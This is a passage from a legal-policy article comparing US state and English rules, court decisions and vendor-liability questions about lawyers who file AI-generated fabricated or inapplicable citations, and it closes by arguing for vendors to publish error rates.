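| Texas, Rule 13 | Preliminary approval June 26, 2026; planned for October 1 | Citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated" | No, except as a groundless filing |
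| Florida, Rule 2.515 | In force since June 15, 2026 | "exist and are accurately cited" | Doubtful |
| Judge Robertson, Eastern District of Oklahoma | Guidelines updated January 6, 2026 | "exist and are accurately represented" | Possibly |

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes furthest in its wording. It would add a comment on verifying authorities before submitting them to a court. The comment's phrase "taken out of context" fits a citation to *Remmer* that omits its limit. An existing comment to the same rule already treats citing an overruled decision or a repealed statute as a false statement of law.

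The proposal would also have lawyers verify the authorities they cite to clients, and use professional judgement about both what they type into a tool and what it produces. This could cover a lawyer who asks about a contract without mentioning that the client bought a machine. The first draft would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" that they used, as quoted in ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. The June version limits the duty to verify to cited authorities.

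But Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* points out that these comments create no new duties. California's Rule 3.3 still forbids only false statements of law that a lawyer makes knowingly or fails to correct. Its competence rule applies to failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A lawyer who makes one ordinary mistake about which law governs might therefore escape discipline even with the new comment. The State Bar's trustees and the California Supreme Court must approve the changes before they take effect.

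California's legislature has considered a similar duty. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* describes SB 574, a bill the state Senate passed, as requiring "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material and correct hallucinations. The extent to which the bill would address inapplicable law depends on what counts as a hallucination.

Texas took the opposite approach. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that they have verified its accuracy. But the official comment excludes disputes about the "interpretation, application, or persuasive force of existing authorities". This exclusion protects lawyers who disagree in good faith about which law governs, but it also means the new duty doesn't cover most inapplicable authority.

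A less noticeable change in the same proposal could make some filings that rely on irrelevant law sanctionable. The current rule allows sanctions for a groundless filing only if the signer also acted in bad faith or to harass someone. The amended rule would require the signer to represent, after reasonable inquiry, that the filing is not groundless. Bad faith and harassment would be separate violations. A motion in a civil case that relied entirely on criminal law, with no argument for extending that law, might then be sanctionable even if the lawyer was sincere. Courts would still have to presume good faith and consider lesser penalties before striking a filing or dismissing a case.

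The Supreme Court of Texas expected the changes to take effect on October 1 but could still revise them after comments closed on September 1. In early September, its *Rules Advisories* listed only the preliminary approval, so lawyers filing in Texas should check for a final order and its exact text.

Florida's rule is already binding. In the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the chief justice also barred local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI, because a patchwork of such orders had developed. A lawyer who gives the right name, page and holding for *Remmer* has arguably cited it accurately even though it does not apply, so the older part of the rule, which requires "good grounds" for a filing, fits this error better. New York's Part 161, according to NY Daily Record (2026), requires people who use AI to understand its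 limitations and to file accurate papers without fictitious authority. "Accurate" could cover a misleading use of real law, but the rule specifically mentions only fictitious authority.

The Oklahoma guidelines, *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), come from the chambers of a single federal magistrate judge, Jason A. Robertson. They say that a filer certifies under Rule 11 that cited authorities exist and are "accurately represented". Those words are the judge's reading of Rule 11 and do not appear in its text. The guidelines also treat "materially inaccurate descriptions of legal authority" as impermissible. Describing *Remmer* without mentioning its limit to criminal cases could fall under that phrase, but a lawyer who stated the limit and relied on the case anyway would only be making a weak argument.

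Robertson requires a person to verify cited authority and does not accept automated output alone, which presumably rules out relying only on a second AI model. He does not ask filers to disclose that they used AI, and a filer who discloses it gets no leniency.

### England and Wales

English barristers have a wider duty of candour than the ABA's Model Rules impose. Their code of conduct forbids them to mislead the court recklessly as well as knowingly, so a barrister can break the rule by citing an inapplicable source without caring whether it applies. Barristers must also take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions and legislation before the court, whereas the Model Rules' duty to disclose authority covers only known authority that is directly adverse.

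The leading English decision on AI research, from June 2025, combined two cases, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. She also misstated a real statute, telling the court that the council had a duty to house him during a review when it only had the power to. She denied using AI. In the second, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quoted passages, did not support the statements they were cited for, or were irrelevant to the application.

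The High Court referred both lawyers to their regulators. Its judgment requires lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources. The court also warned managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers that in future cases it would ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

England also has an older rule that deals with unneeded authority more directly than any of the new American measures. A 2001 practice direction for the civil courts requires advocates to state, for each authority they cite, the proposition it demonstrates and the passages that support it. If they cite more than one authority for the same proposition, they must explain why. A lawyer who had to write down what *Remmer* decided, and in which passages, would have a good chance of noticing its limit. The exercise would achieve much less if the lawyer had AI write the statements.

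### Lawyer, firm and vendor

Managers and supervisors also have duties when they don't use the AI tools themselves. Under Rule 5.1, a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules, and supervisors must do the same for the lawyers they oversee. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for overseeing nonlawyers, including outside services. Formal Opinion 512 applies both rules to AI by calling for clear policies and training in what the tools can and cannot do. The State Bar of California has given managers similar advice. A supervisor is responsible for another lawyer's violation only if the supervisor ordered or approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

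In August 2026, lawyers for the insurer State Farm apologised for AI errors in a Los Angeles suit over repairs to a burned house. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, one of them had used an AI tool called Irys, which she wrongly thought was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. She found seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, incorrect case names, and quotations that were not in the cited cases. The lead trial lawyer, who had not known that she used AI, accepted full responsibility and said that the firm had updated its AI policy. The firm also filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *State Farm Defense Counsel Acknowledged AI-Assisted Filings in Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor*.

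Under Formal Opinion 512, a mistaken belief about what a tool checks is a sign of inadequate competence. Whether the lead lawyer complied with Rule 5.1 would depend on what he and the firm had done beforehand, including whether anyone had told the lawyers which tools were connected to Westlaw. Even if Irys had checked its citations, the check would not have shown whether the real ones applied to a dispute over house repairs. Firms could reduce confusion about what a tool checks by listing, for each approved tool, which of the five checks it performs and which it leaves to the lawyer.

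State Farm told CalMatters that it expects outside lawyers to confirm that their filings are accurate. It did not answer when asked whether it requests firms' AI policies before hiring them. A client that sends a firm a lot of work could easily ask for them, and could also require a record of who checked each authority.

Professional conduct rules do not bind the companies that sell these tools. Software vendors typically don't promise that a product's output is correct, and their contracts often limit their liability to about what the customer has paid. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a year for a tool, and a client loses a $500,000 claim because of a wrong deadline. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the vendor would owe at most 2% of the loss. Rule 1.8(h) forbids lawyers to limit their own malpractice liability to a client in advance unless another lawyer advises the client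 on the agreement.

Vendors must follow the law on deceptive advertising. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" to consumers. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and may no longer claim that its product performs like a human lawyer without evidence. A narrower promise, such as LexisNexis's 2024 claim about its linked citations, is harder to challenge because it can be literally true.

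### Stricter duties for lawyers or published error rates?

Supporters of stricter duties argue that only the lawyer knows the client's facts and can decide whether a source applies to them. A judge also needs someone to hold responsible, and the person who signed the filing is easy to identify. *A Ceaseless Struggle Stopping Attorneys from Citing Fake AI Generated Content* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, calls for "buck-stops-here accountability" whenever a lawyer delegates work to generative AI. Pfefferkorn's *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes* (2026) describes a "growing epidemic" of court filings tainted by AI. Midpage, a vendor, also supports California's proposals in its *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). It sells a research tool that links to its sources, so it stands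 to gain if lawyers have to verify more.

However, existing rules already require lawyers to find the applicable law, and the number of known AI errors has kept growing. The rise may reflect wider use of AI, but it gives little reason to think that restating that duty would change much.

Under Formal Opinion 512, the amount of checking required depends on the tool, but a lawyer cannot judge how much checking a tool needs without data on its errors. Requiring vendors to publish error rates would provide that data. A reliable estimate takes hundreds of questions, and it makes little sense for thousands of firms to repeat that work when the vendor could do it once, with real questions from its customers.

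Vendors can fairly object that their products change often, so a published rate could soon be out of date. A company could also improve its figure by choosing easy questions or having the tool decline to answer more often. Lawyers might check answers less after seeing a low rate, which would be dangerous if the rate counted only invented cases.

Most of these problems have practical remedies. An independent body could choose the questions, and vendors could report the product version, the test date, how often the tool declined to answer, and separate rates for invented, misdescribed and inapplicable authority. For inapplicable authority in particular, these steps would probably help more than another duty on lawyers, who already have to verify what they file but have little evidence about which tools cause the problem.

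State bars have no direct power over most vendors, but they could, for example, use the flexibility in Formal Opinion 512 to advise lawyers to reduce their checking only if the vendor has published current error rates for that kind of task. This would give firms a reason to prefer those products and vendors a reason to test them. Bars would also have to make clear that a low average error rate does not excuse a lawyer from comparing the cited law with the client's facts.
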